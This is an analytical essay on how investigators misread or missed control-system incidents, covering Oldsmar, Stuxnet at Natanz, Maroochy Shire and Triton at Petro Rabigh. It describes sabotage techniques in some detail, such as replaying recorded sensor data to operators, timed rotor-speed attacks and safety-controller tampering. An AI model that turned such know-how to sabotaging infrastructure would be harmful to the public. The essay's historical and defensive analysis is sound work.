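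### What the city manager and the FBI said

Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's city manager in 2021, had stood beside Gualtieri at the announcement. On 20 March 2023 he told a conference of public administrators that the incident was a "non-event", fixed in two minutes. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) quotes him as saying that the FBI had investigated for four months and found no evidence of access from outside. He said the employee who had supposedly caught the hacker had probably caused the incident himself by "banging on his keyboard".

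In the longer quotation in FOX 13's *'Hack' of Oldsmar water plant reported two years ago*, Braithwaite added that the banging had made the program switch through some of its tabs. This would explain why the operator thought he saw someone opening one function after another. It is a weaker explanation for Gualtieri's statement that the hacker had taken control of the mouse.

Braithwaite's account is second-hand and inconsistent about how certain the FBI was. He said at one point that the FBI had concluded "it didn't happen", but the Tampa Bay Times (2023) also reports that he called the keyboard explanation the FBI's prevailing theory. He was well placed to know but hardly neutral, since state investigators had criticised his city's security.

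On 11 April 2023 the FBI finally issued its own statement, saying it was "not able to confirm that this incident was initiated by a targeted cyber intrusion". That is much weaker than Braithwaite's version. The FBI didn't say it had ruled out an intrusion, and it didn't mention the employee or a keyboard. The word "targeted" might even allow for an intruder who found the plant by chance. ABC Action News nevertheless reported that the FBI now said no attack had happened, which overstated the evidence against an attack, just as the evidence for one had been overstated in 2021.

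Weiss, who had publicised the Illinois reports, gave a third version in Control Global, writing that someone with remote access had mistyped a value. In Braithwaite's version, there was probably no remote user. The sheriff's office refused a request for its records in February 2021 because the criminal investigation was active, and it still described the case as open in April 2023.

A mistake by an authorized user now looks more likely than an attack. The FBI had months to find an intruder and couldn't confirm one, and the number itself looks like a typing error. But this isn't certain, because staff shared usernames and passwords, according to Idaho National Laboratory, and the FBI could have missed an intruder whose login looked like a supervisor's.

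### Joining a log entry to a failure

After the Illinois pump failed, someone searched the logs and found an entry that nobody present could explain. The intelligence center wrongly reported that the activity recorded in the entry had caused the failure. Readers of the report could not easily tell which parts came from the log and which part was a guess, and most had no reason to call the contractor.

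Something similar may have happened at Oldsmar. The staff who noticed the 8:00 session thought it was ordinary, because supervisors connected all the time. After the lye setting changed, the session was treated as the first of two hacks. The sheriff's office did not explain in its press release how detectives had ruled out a supervisor. Braithwaite says detectives learned that the plant had five computers with remote access, set up that way for a consultant, and assumed that somebody had used this access to attack. The access was a real weakness, but it shows only that an attack was possible.

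In *When Intrusions Don't Align*, the security company Dragos describes a coincidence that was even easier to mistake for evidence of an attack. Someone had planted malicious code on the website of a Florida water construction company, and a computer on the city of Oldsmar's network visited that site at 9:49 a.m. on the day of the incident. Dragos investigated further and found that the code had profiled more than 1,000 computers over 58 days, collecting details of their browsers without trying to break into them. Its best assessment was that criminals wanted the data to make their network of infected machines look like ordinary web users. It concluded, with medium confidence, that the code had not directly compromised any organisation.

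The visit at 9:49 also came too late to explain one part of the story, the access at 8:00. Industrial Cyber still linked the malicious code to the hack in its headline, *Water utility contractor hosted malicious code that led to Oldsmar plant hack*.

Reporters had made much the same mistake about a Vermont electricity company at the end of 2016. Investigators found malware on an employee's laptop, but it was a common type and probably unrelated to the Russian campaign in the news. Fortune (2017) reported that US officials had apparently given the Washington Post an incomplete account before investigators could work out what had happened.

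### Warning people before the facts are in

There is a good case for announcing a suspected attack early, because the method used to get into one plant may work at others, and waiting for proof delays the warning to them. Oldsmar's mayor, Eric Seidel, said the important thing was to "put everybody on notice", according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2021). Officials alerted other municipalities in the area and encouraged them to check their own safeguards. Attacks can affect many water systems. In July 2026, one hit more than 30 in Minnesota, as McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*.

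Utilities also often disclosed too little. Krebs on Security (2021) found that security specialists were most surprised that they had heard about Oldsmar at all. No law then required water plants to report such incidents, and WaterISAC's managing director, Michael Arceneaux, said that some utilities feared giving hackers useful information. Jennifer Lyn Walker, also of WaterISAC, still defended the attention to Oldsmar in 2023 because the investigation had exposed weaknesses that many small utilities share.

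These are good reasons to speak early, but they don't require anyone to claim more than they know. The Illinois center could have issued something like this:

> A pump at a water district has failed. The logs show a login from a Russian address in June, under a contractor's name. We have not yet spoken to the contractor, and we do not know whether the login was related to the failure. Please check your own remote logins and tell us about any you cannot explain.

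Gualtieri could have said that an operator had seen the lye setting jump and corrected it, and that detectives were investigating whether the cause was a break-in, a mistake by a remote user or a mistake at the plant. He could also have said that other utilities should secure their remote access in the meantime.

Such a warning would probably have had less effect on budgets. Braithwaite recalled that other city managers thanked him for months, because any request for cybersecurity money had become "an absolute yes". But much of the practical advice was sound whether or not there had been a hacker. The federal agencies recommended physical limits, such as a chemical pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose, which work as well against a typing error as against an attack. Software that refused a setting of 11,100 would also protect against both.

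An early warning also needs a follow-up. Dragos sent its customers an alert on 17 February 2021, before it understood the malicious website, and later published the less frightening explanation. No similar follow-up on Oldsmar appeared for two years. If Braithwaite is right about the four months, the FBI had finished its investigation by the summer of 2021. But Jen Easterly, CISA's director, cited Oldsmar at a budget hearing in April 2022 in support of a $1 billion grant programme. An EPA official cited it again in March 2023 while announcing new cybersecurity rules for the water sector, the same month that Braithwaite called it a non-event.

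## Stuxnet and the centrifuges at Natanz

Stuxnet was a malicious program designed to strain and break centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, while the control room showed normal readings. Its makers wanted the attack to look like faulty machinery, whereas officials in Illinois and Florida announced attacks that investigators could not confirm. One version was circulating by November 2007, but the first public report came in June 2010, from an antivirus company in Belarus.

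In *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, Aanonsen (2025) attributes Stuxnet mainly to the United States and Israel, but warns that the record of the operation depends on opaque and selectively available sources. Much of it comes from officials who talked to journalists. How Stuxnet worked is better established because analysts could examine the code.

### Machines that broke anyway

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Less than 1% is the lighter uranium-235, which reactors and bombs need in higher concentrations. A gas centrifuge separates the two. Operators feed a uranium gas into a rotor, a tall, thin-walled cylinder that spins about a thousand times a second. The heavier molecules collect near the wall and the lighter ones nearer the middle, so one pipe can draw off slightly enriched gas and another slightly depleted gas. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, operators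 connect many in a "cascade". At Natanz, a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages.

Iran's IR-1 centrifuge was based on a European design from around 1970 that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. Ralph Langner, a specialist in the security of industrial controllers, concludes in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that Iran never got it to run reliably. Iran probably lowered the gas pressure to reduce stress on the rotors, and the machines performed at best half as well as they should have. But Iran could make IR-1s faster than they failed.

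*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, who put the centrifuges' failure rate at up to 10% a year. With about 8,700 centrifuges installed, a 10% rate would mean more than two breakages a day.

The plant had a protection system for this. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast-closing valves. When a rotor started to shake, the system closed the valves to cut off the machine, so engineers could replace it while the rest of the cascade kept running. If the system cut off several machines in one stage, the gas pressure in the others rose, so Iran also gave each stage an exhaust valve to release the excess.

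The control room's screens showed a running centrifuge as a green dot and an isolated one as a grey dot. Langner points out that official photographs of President Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit show a screen with two grey dots, which nobody had tried to hide.

A single grey dot was therefore very weak evidence of sabotage. Operators would see some whether or not anyone was attacking the plant, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. Only an unusual number or pattern of breakages could have been strong evidence of an attack.

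### Closing the valves

Engineers usually program an industrial controller from an ordinary Windows computer and then leave the controller to run by itself. Stuxnet targeted controllers made by the German company Siemens, which engineers program with software called Step 7. It infected computers that had Step 7 and used them to put its own code on the controllers.

The oldest version of Stuxnet that analysts have examined attacked the valves. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reports that the makers of this version may have been working on it as early as November 2005. The malware spread only through infected Step 7 project files, so someone had to open one on the right computer.

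Once on a controller of the protection system, the malicious code sat between the controller's normal program and the plant's sensors and valves. Most of the time it passed signals through unchanged. When it detected a particular combination of conditions in the plant, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and fed them to the normal program in a loop. The program kept running on the recorded readings, but its commands no longer reached the valves. The operators' screens and any automatic alarms received the same recorded readings.

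The code then isolated 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade it attacked, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). The code closed off every machine in the first two and last two stages, where gas leaves the cascade, and none in the stage where gas enters. Gas kept flowing in and could not get out, so pressure rose in the remaining machines.

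The exhaust valves should have released the excess pressure. Separate pressure controllers operated those valves, and Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet changed the calibration of the pressure sensors. The controllers would then have treated any reading as normal and never opened the valves.

If the attack had continued, the gas could have solidified and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once. The attackers' code prevented this by monitoring the centrifuges, probably through the vibration sensors, and stopping the attack in time. Langner infers that the attackers wanted to strain the rotors so that these would break early, though not necessarily during the attack, because Iranian engineers would have traced a mass failure to its cause fairly easily.

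Such a delay removes one of responders' best clues, the close timing between cause and effect, which linked CrowdStrike's update to the crashes. If a rotor breaks two weeks after seven minutes of high pressure, an investigator has no reason to look at those seven minutes.

### Changing the speed

In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method, which changed the speed of the rotors. The new version could also spread by itself through local networks and USB sticks. In its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), the security company Symantec traced the infections it had collected back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The first infection dated from 23 June 2009, about 12 hours after the attackers compiled the program. The control systems at Natanz had no internet connection, and Langner thinks contractors unknowingly carried Stuxnet inside on laptops and USB sticks.

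A frequency converter sets the speed of each centrifuge's motor. For the IR-1, 1,000 hertz (Hz) corresponds to 1,000 turns a second. Before changing anything, Stuxnet checked that it had reached the right kind of plant by looking for one model of Siemens controller, a particular communications module, and at least 33 frequency converters of two types, made by Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Tehran. It then counted reports from the converters until it had enough to show that the motors had been running between 807 and 1,210 Hz. This count would take about 13 days.

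These checks also helped to hide Stuxnet. By the end of September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Almost none of the infected computers had any connection to a centrifuge, and a less selective program might have damaged other factories and attracted attention much sooner.

After the first 13 days, the attack on plants with Vacon converters ran in a cycle:

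| Step | What Stuxnet did | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised the speed towards 1,410 Hz | 15 minutes |
| 2 | Let the plant run normally | about 27 days |
| 3 | Slowed the rotors towards 2 Hz, then set the speed to 1,064 Hz | 50 minutes |
| 4 | Let the plant run normally, then returned to step 1 | about 27 days |

Stuxnet interfered with the motors for 65 minutes in about 53 days, so an engineer who measured a rotor's true speed at a random moment would have had less than one chance in a thousand of catching the attack.

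At 1,410 Hz, the wall of an IR-1 rotor would move at 443 metres a second, about as fast as its aluminium can go without tearing apart. The rotors may not have reached that speed. Albright and colleagues calculated that at the acceleration Stuxnet set, 0.3525 Hz per second, a rotor would gain about 317 Hz in 15 minutes. Iran often ran its centrifuges at 1,007 Hz, so they would have reached about 1,324 Hz. That might still have broken them, because a rotor vibrates violently at certain critical speeds and there may be one in that range.

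Slowing the rotors was also dangerous, because an IR-1 normally runs above some of its critical speeds and has to pass through them on the way down and again on the way up. Langner describes the second attack as bringing the centrifuges almost to a stop. Albright and colleagues thought the centrifuges might slow by less than 200 Hz before the 50 minutes were over, in which case many more would have survived.

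### What the operators saw

The monitoring software would have shown normal readings during both kinds of attack, but analysts disagree about how the speed attack produced them. Symantec reports that Stuxnet recorded earlier frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software. Langner insists that only the valve attack used a recording. He says that in the speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the controller's normal program, including the part that updated the speeds in the controller's memory, so the monitoring software would have kept reading the last values from before the attack.

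Langner's version makes sense given how the plant behaves. Operators watch pressure closely because it can drift, so the attackers had good reason to show them a realistic recording. Rotor speed stays constant in normal operation, so a frozen reading looks normal. Schneier's *More Stuxnet News* quotes a New York Times article that compared the replay to a security tape in a bank robbery. If Langner is right, the comparison fits the valve attack but not the speed attack.

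Stuxnet also hid its code from the engineers by replacing the Step 7 file that handles communication with the controller. If an engineer opened the controller's main program, the replacement file returned a clean copy, and if the engineer installed a new version, the file infected it on the way. An engineer who suspected the controller and checked it from an infected computer would have found nothing wrong, and might have gone back to looking for bad bearings.

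Some checks would have exposed the sabotage. Staff could have used a clean computer to read the controller's real program. People in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 rotors slow down and speed up again, if they had taken off their ear protection at the right time. Infected computers running Siemens's monitoring software also sent the controllers a request every five seconds for data that should not have existed, and Langner's laboratory spotted that traffic within hours of looking. But someone at Natanz would first have needed a reason to distrust equipment that seemed to be working.

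Langner estimates that the attackers spent well over half of Stuxnet's development budget on hiding it.

### What the inspectors saw

The IAEA's quarterly reports counted how many cascades were running. Natanz had three modules of 18 cascades each, and the worst trouble was in the second, A26. Albright and colleagues took these figures from the reports:

| Module A26 | Enriching uranium | Under vacuum, not enriching | Disconnected |
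|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

The 11 disconnected cascades held 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, presumably because they had broken. The journalist Kim Zetter (2011) puts the number at 1,000 to 2,000 over a few months, and reports that inspectors, whom she does not name, were stunned by footage from surveillance cameras outside the cascade rooms. Iran did not have to explain the replacements, and the inspectors officially had no right to ask, because their job was to track nuclear material rather than broken equipment.

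The losses were well above normal. At 10% a year, the plant would have lost about 220 centrifuges in three months, so losing 1,000 in a similar period would be four to five times the usual rate. If centrifuges broke independently, even 300 failures in three months would have been very unlikely. But one crashing centrifuge can destroy others with its shock wave, and machines with parts from the same bad batch may fail together. The high count suggested that many of the failures had a common cause, and a manufacturing defect would have been an obvious candidate.

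Other figures made an attack look less likely. In the first module, A24, at least 17 of the 18 cascades were enriching uranium at every count from August 2009 to August 2010, as one might expect if A26 simply had worse machines. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, so someone who followed only production would have seen an improvement.

### What the Iranians thought

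According to the best-known account, managers at the plant blamed human error. Aanonsen takes this from David Sanger's book *Confront and Conceal* (2012), which relies on interviews with American government personnel who took part in the operation, so it is not an Iranian account. The story is plausible, and Sanger's sources may have had good intelligence from inside Natanz. But they were also describing how thoroughly they had fooled an adversary, and Langner remarks that they seemed eager to boast.

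Iranian officials spoke publicly about Stuxnet in November 2010, after it had become world news. Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said on 23 November that a virus had reached the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago", and that vigilance had prevented it from doing harm. Six days later, Reuters reported that President Ahmadinejad had admitted that enemies had used software to create problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". The two statements are hard to reconcile, and both men had reasons to play down the damage.

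Salehi's date matches the first infections in Symantec's records, but he did not say when Iran discovered the virus. A former member of Iran's computer emergency response team told Langner that the team did no tests of its own in 2010 and instead followed the findings Langner's group had published.

### From restarting computers to centrifuges

The discovery began with computers in Iran that kept restarting. VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, found the malware and reported on 17 June 2010 that it spread from USB sticks through a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files. Microsoft had not yet fixed the flaw, so other antivirus companies were interested in the malware regardless of its purpose.

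Analysts took months to work out Stuxnet's purpose. On 19 July, Siemens said it was looking into reports of malware on its monitoring systems. On 6 August, Symantec reported that Stuxnet could change the code on an industrial controller and hide the change. By then analysts had strong evidence of intended sabotage but did not know the target. The February 2011 edition of Symantec's dossier still included a line giving a gas pipeline or a power plant as examples of targets. Langner's team had concluded that the target was the Iranian nuclear programme, but Langner recalls that for months nobody wanted to believe it.

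A Dutch expert on Profibus, the network standard that connected the controllers to the motors' power supplies, then answered a public appeal from Symantec. With this help, Symantec worked out that Stuxnet would attack only if it found frequency converters from the Finnish or the Iranian manufacturer. In November, the Institute for Science and International Security matched the 1,064 Hz in the code to the nominal speed that knowledgeable officials gave for the IR-1. In December, Albright and colleagues at the same institute compared the code with the IAEA's figures and asked whether Stuxnet had broken the 1,000 centrifuges.

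The IAEA had reported the 11 disconnected cascades on 18 February 2010, four months before VirusBlokAda's discovery. Until then, outside experts had usually attributed the IR-1's troubles to mechanical failures or operating problems. The broken machines had not led anyone outside Iran to look publicly for malicious code. Finding the code later gave analysts a reason to re-examine the breakdowns.

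The valve version stayed hidden for longer, although antivirus companies could have examined it from the start. In 2007 someone uploaded it to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, but nobody recognised it as malware for about six years, until analysts identified it using what they had learned from the later versions. Langner doubts they would ever have found it if the attackers had not moved on to a more conspicuous program.

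### How many centrifuges did Stuxnet break?

Stuxnet's code is very good evidence of what the attackers intended, but it cannot show how many centrifuges they broke. Langner, who did as much as anyone to explain the attack, concedes that the problems described in the IAEA's 2009 reports could in theory have had a completely different cause.

Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet was "a reasonable explanation" for the damage in module A26 because the losses came within months of the first known infections and the speeds in the code suited the IR-1 centrifuge. They found the main alternative, a batch of badly made centrifuges, less convincing. It would be odd for Iran to build its second module worse than its first, and bad parts would not explain why the machines ran well for so long before failing.

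They also acknowledged gaps in the case. Nobody could confirm that the plant used either of the two types of frequency converter. Safety systems that Stuxnet did not control might have saved many of the rotors. Module A24 showed no obvious damage, perhaps because it had different equipment or because Iran replaced its broken machines quickly.

The timing also complicates the case for Stuxnet. Two of A26's cascades had stopped enriching by 12 August 2009, only 50 days after the first known infection. The speed attack needed about 13 days of observation first, so Stuxnet would have had to reach the controllers within about five weeks of that infection to cause the decline. That is possible, but the much larger losses between November and January fit the timing better.

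Ivanka Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, disputed the view that Stuxnet was a successful attack. She called the evidence of its impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and judged the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* summarises her argument, based on the IAEA's inventory data, that the plant's performance improved every year, including the period when Stuxnet was supposedly damaging it. She allowed that it might have improved faster without Stuxnet. She also argued that the attack may have helped Iran overall, by making it more careful about security and persuading other countries that its programme had suffered a major setback.

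Barzashka's figures are good evidence that Stuxnet didn't cripple Iran's enrichment program, but much weaker evidence that few centrifuges broke, because Iran had plenty of spares. Langner estimates that in the summer of 2010 Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so it could have lost 1,000 and still increased production.

Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) quotes a draft in which Albright's institute concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. This is much closer to Barzashka's position than the headlines about 1,000 destroyed machines suggest.

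They still differed on how much the lost centrifuges mattered. The institute argued, in a report quoted by Iran Times, that Iran might be nearing a limit on the number of IR-1s it could build, which would make each loss more serious. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Sceptics can cite this growth, but it is weak evidence about the months when the attack was running, because most of the period came after Stuxnet was discovered. Kaspersky Lab put the overall setback at five years or more and Langner put it at two, while Barzashka thought there was none.

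If the plant normally lost 220 centrifuges in three months, about 780 of the 1,000 would need another explanation. Stuxnet could account for all of them, or a bad batch of parts could account for most. The figure of 220 is also doubtful, because some of the breakage that officials regarded as normal may have been sabotage. Albright and colleagues cited an interview from mid-2008 as evidence that IR-1s broke unusually often before Stuxnet, but they were writing before anyone knew about the valve version, which was already in circulation by mid-2008.

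Once analysts knew about Stuxnet, they could also easily blame it for too much. In November 2010 Iran stopped enrichment at Natanz for up to a week without giving a reason, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2010) speculated that Stuxnet was responsible. A month later Albright and colleagues asked whether the malware had caused damage or whether Iran had stopped the plant to remove it. Both guesses were sensible, but a plant full of IR-1s could have stopped for other reasons.

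The plant's maintenance logs might settle much of the dispute. If the speed attack was responsible, rotors should have broken in bursts about 27 days apart. Stuxnet could synchronise its attacks, so each burst might have affected as many as six cascades at once. Failures caused by badly made parts would not follow that schedule. The logs would be less useful for the valve attack, since a strained rotor might break at any time afterwards. No such logs are public, and nobody outside Iran knows how many of the controllers at Natanz were infected.

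## Sabotage repaired as equipment failure in Queensland and Saudi Arabia

Two other missed attacks have better records than Stuxnet of how engineers explained the failures. At a sewage system in Queensland in 2000 and a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017, engineers mistook sabotage for equipment failure and put the equipment back into service, and it failed again.

### Faults in a new system

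Maroochy Shire, a rural district about 100 kilometres north of Brisbane, had 142 sewage pumping stations. A contractor called Hunter Watertech had recently fitted each one with a small computer, the PDS Compact 500, which started and stopped the pumps and sent alarms to a central computer over a private radio network. Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (2008) describes the faults that followed. Pumps stopped when they should have been running, and alarms never reached the central computer, which also lost contact with some stations.

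Idaho National Laboratory's *Insider Attack on the Maroochy Shire Sewerage Control System in 2000* (2022) reports that the trouble began in late January 2000. Until then the system had never recorded more than three or four faults a day.

Installation errors were the obvious explanation because the system was new, and a badly configured radio network could easily lose contact with stations and drop their alarms. Since a few faults a day were normal, the first extra ones would hardly have stood out. Staff also had no precedent to suggest sabotage, because this became the first widely known case of someone maliciously breaking into a control system. Mark Tripcony, operations coordinator at Maroochy Water Services, recalled in Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul* that staff initially suspected a neighbouring control system or poorly implemented software.

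Hunter Watertech came back, reinstalled the software and checked the system thoroughly. Operators inspected pipes and valves and found nothing wrong, but the faults continued. Robert Stringfellow, the civil engineer in charge of the water and sewage systems, later said it had been easier at first to blame installation errors. After the reinstallation, though, the stations' settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced automatically.

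Nobody could see where the changes came from because the system reported states such as "pump running" or "tank full" but kept no record of commands. In early February, Hunter Watertech added a program that logged control messages and radio traffic.

### Two stations with one number

A Hunter Watertech employee named Yager took over the investigation and recorded all traffic on the radio network. The messages causing the trouble seemed to come from pumping station 14. Yager went there and found the station working properly, with no sign of tampering.

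He suspected that another PDS Compact 500 was using the station's number, 14, so he changed the real station's number to 3. Genuine messages from the station would then carry the number 3, and any marked 14 would come from a device that did not belong on the network. Messages marked 14 kept arriving. If the station's own computer had been faulty, its bad messages should have changed number too.

On 16 March Yager communicated with the false station 14 over the network and temporarily blocked its messages. His own computer was then briefly locked out, and the intruder returned as station 1. A broken radio might send nonsense for weeks, but it would not change its station number just after someone had blocked the old one. According to Idaho National Laboratory, this was the date when the council and its contractor understood that they were under attack, after nearly two months of troubleshooting.

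Knowing this did not stop the intruder, who had the right equipment and could transmit from a car. The central computer kept losing control, and the council had to send workers out to run pumps by hand. On 26 March a station overflowed, and about 800,000 litres of raw sewage polluted more than 500 metres of open drain in a residential area before reaching a tidal canal. Abrams and Weiss also list local parks, rivers and the grounds of a Hyatt Regency hotel among the places polluted.

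The spill came ten days after the engineers worked out that the faults were deliberate. An earlier diagnosis would have given them more time to find the transmitter, though it might not have prevented the spill.

### How police caught Vitek Boden

Yager and others later testified that the intruder knew the system in more detail than the council's technical staff were likely to. This suggested that the intruder had helped install it. Vitek Boden had been Hunter Watertech's site supervisor on the project for about two years, until he resigned in December 1999. He then asked the council for a job, and it turned him down in January, the month the faults began.

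By 23 April Boden was under surveillance. That evening, between about 7:30 and 9:00, someone using station 4's number disabled the alarms at four pumping stations. Around 10 p.m. police stopped Boden's car. Inside they found a PDS Compact 500 set to number 4, a laptop with the program Hunter Watertech used to configure these devices, and a two-way radio tuned to the council's repeater stations. The serial number on the PDS Compact 500 showed that it belonged to Hunter Watertech. The laptop's startup and shutdown times were consistent with the attacks in Yager's log.

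It is less clear how much luck was involved in catching Boden. Abrams and Weiss write in their overview that a policeman happened to stop him for a traffic violation, but in their detailed account he was under surveillance. According to Computerwoche, private investigators hired by Maroochy Water Services told the police where he was. The detailed account draws on the court case and is probably the most reliable.

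Abrams and Weiss report that Boden drove around sending commands on at least 46 occasions between 28 February and 23 April.

At his trial, Boden argued that a malfunction or a mistake by council employees could have produced some of the messages. This was reasonable, because on one day the log contained three identical messages from numbers 000, 099 and 004, and the prosecution blamed him only for the last. Whatever sent the other two might have sent the third as well. The prosecution's technical witnesses replied that all three came from the configuration program, and that maintenance staff had sent the other two while trying to undo the damage. This is plausible, but it also shows that when people repair a system while investigating it, their commands end up in the same log as the intruder's and can look just like them.

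The court record in Queensland Judgments lists 30 convictions, most for using a restricted computer with intent to cause detriment or damage, and a sentence of two years in prison. Abrams and Weiss report that Boden's appeal failed, but in May 2002 the Court of Appeal set aside six of the convictions and left the sentence unchanged. One question on appeal was whether the evidence supported the verdicts, so the prosecution had probably overreached on some individual intrusions, even with Yager's log and the equipment from the car.

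The council spent A$176,000 on the incident and Hunter Watertech more than A$500,000. The attack had left so many problems that the number of faults did not return to normal until October, six months after the last intrusion. An engineer who saw a pump fail that June would have been seeing the effects of the earlier sabotage, not a new attack.

### The safety system at Petro Rabigh

Petro Rabigh is a large refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. Ordinary controllers run the process, and a separate "safety instrumented system" stops it when conditions become dangerous, for example by cutting off the flow of gas when the pressure gets too high. If the safety system fails to act, the result could be an explosion or a release of toxic hydrogen sulphide.

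The plant used Triconex safety controllers made by the French company Schneider Electric. Dragos' *TRISIS Malware* (2017) explains that each controller has three processors running the same program. The processors vote on every output, and if one's result differs from the other two, the controller takes that processor out of service. Engineers design these systems to stop the plant when it might be unsafe to keep running, because a needless stop only costs money.

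On a Saturday evening in June 2017, one of the Triconex controllers shut down part of the plant. According to a 2019 E&E News account based on interviews and non-public documents, everything seemed to be working normally and nobody could see why the controller had shut it down.

A mechanical fault was an easy explanation to accept because a safety controller that trips when nothing is wrong looks like it has a faulty part. Engineering teams usually look after these devices, not security teams, so the people who responded were used to looking for broken equipment. Nobody had yet found malware designed to attack a safety system.

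What happened next is disputed. Julian Gutmanis, an Australian security specialist who worked on the August investigation, described the June one at a conference in January 2019. According to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019), he said that Schneider had collected logs and diagnostics, checked the machine's mechanics, studied the data in its laboratory, and dealt with what it thought was a mechanical problem. Schneider replied that it had not been on site. By its account, the plant had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California, and their memory had been cleared when they lost power. The laboratory could test only whether they performed their safety function, and they did, so Schneider sent them back.

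Neither account is ideal, because Gutmanis was not there in June and Schneider had its reputation to protect. E&E News reports that Schneider's specialists ran tests on site, which supports Gutmanis on that point. The engineers settled on a mechanical failure, but no one has said publicly that they found a broken part.

The plant restarted after seven days, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *TRITON Malware Attack Against Petro Rabigh* (2022).

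### What responders found after August

At 7:43 p.m. on 4 August the safety system shut the plant down again, and this time six controllers were involved. The engineers in the control room again saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. Both shutdowns happened on weekend evenings, when few engineers were at work, but the timing was a weak clue because two days in seven are weekend days. The number of controllers was a better clue, because six are very unlikely to develop separate mechanical faults at the same moment, though they could all share a software bug.

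Engineers searched more widely and found unusual communications between the plant's office network and its operational workstations, which should have been kept apart. Petro Rabigh called in a team from Saudi Aramco, which part-owned the plant, and Gutmanis came with it. The team interviewed employees and at first could not rule out an insider. Then it found attack tools on the engineering workstation, where engineers programmed the safety controllers. Gutmanis said in CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019) that the attackers had been inside so long that they grew complacent and left tools behind.

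The plant also had unrelated malware, some of which had been there for years, so finding malware was not enough to explain the shutdown. One set of files could explain it, because it was written for this type of safety controller. The security company FireEye, which Petro Rabigh hired to continue the investigation, called this malware Triton. Dragos, which found it independently in November, called it Trisis.

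Triton ran on the engineering workstation, disguised as Schneider's software for analysing the controllers' logs. The code it added to a controller's memory let the attackers read and change the controller's programming remotely. Each controller had a physical key switch that blocked new code when the key was in the "run" position, but staff had left some of the keys in the "program" position.

The attackers do not seem to have wanted a shutdown. In a report quoted in Security Affairs' *New Triton malware detected in attacks against a Critical Infrastructure operator*, FireEye concluded with "moderate confidence" that they stopped the plant inadvertently while developing a way to cause physical damage. Wylie gives a good technical reason for this view in *TRISIS Takeaways*, which is that anyone who could reach the controllers could have shut the plant down with much simpler commands, without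 installing a hidden means of access. With that access, attackers could have disabled the safety system and then used the ordinary controls to push the plant into a dangerous state.

American prosecutors gave a more detailed account in an indictment from June 2021, unsealed the following March, which charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a Russian defence research institute, over the attack. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* summarises the charges. Gladkikh allegedly installed an early version of Triton in June 2017 on a controller with its key in the program position, and the safety system shut the refinery down within minutes. He allegedly came back with a revised version, which copied itself to other controllers over several hours before causing the second shutdown. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government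 Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* notes that these are allegations, but they fit what responders found at the plant.

### The attackers' own bug

The attackers had tried to take control of the one system that could shut the plant down in an emergency, but a mistake in their code triggered a shutdown. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) reports that the safety system stopped the process when a check of its code failed. Idaho National Laboratory adds that the check compared the code on the redundant processors. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware.

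If Triton had worked properly, there would have been no shutdown in June to investigate. The plant would have kept running with a safety system its operators no longer controlled, and they might not have found out until an emergency.

The engineers who diagnosed a malfunction in June were partly right, but the software that had malfunctioned was the attackers', not Schneider's. Asking about motive would not have helped them much. A week's outage at one plant, with no damage and no demand for money, would have looked like a strange goal for a sophisticated attacker, and it was not the attackers' goal. An investigator who reasoned that nobody had a motive to cause this particular failure would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

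According to the FBI, the attackers broke into a file server after the August shutdown to find out how the plant had responded.

### What the first investigations did not examine

In both cases the supplier checked its own product. Hunter Watertech checked whether it had installed the control system correctly, and Schneider checked whether its processors still worked. Both checks were sensible, but neither could explain the failures if the product passed. An employee of Hunter Watertech eventually exposed the intruder in Queensland, so using suppliers was not in itself the mistake.

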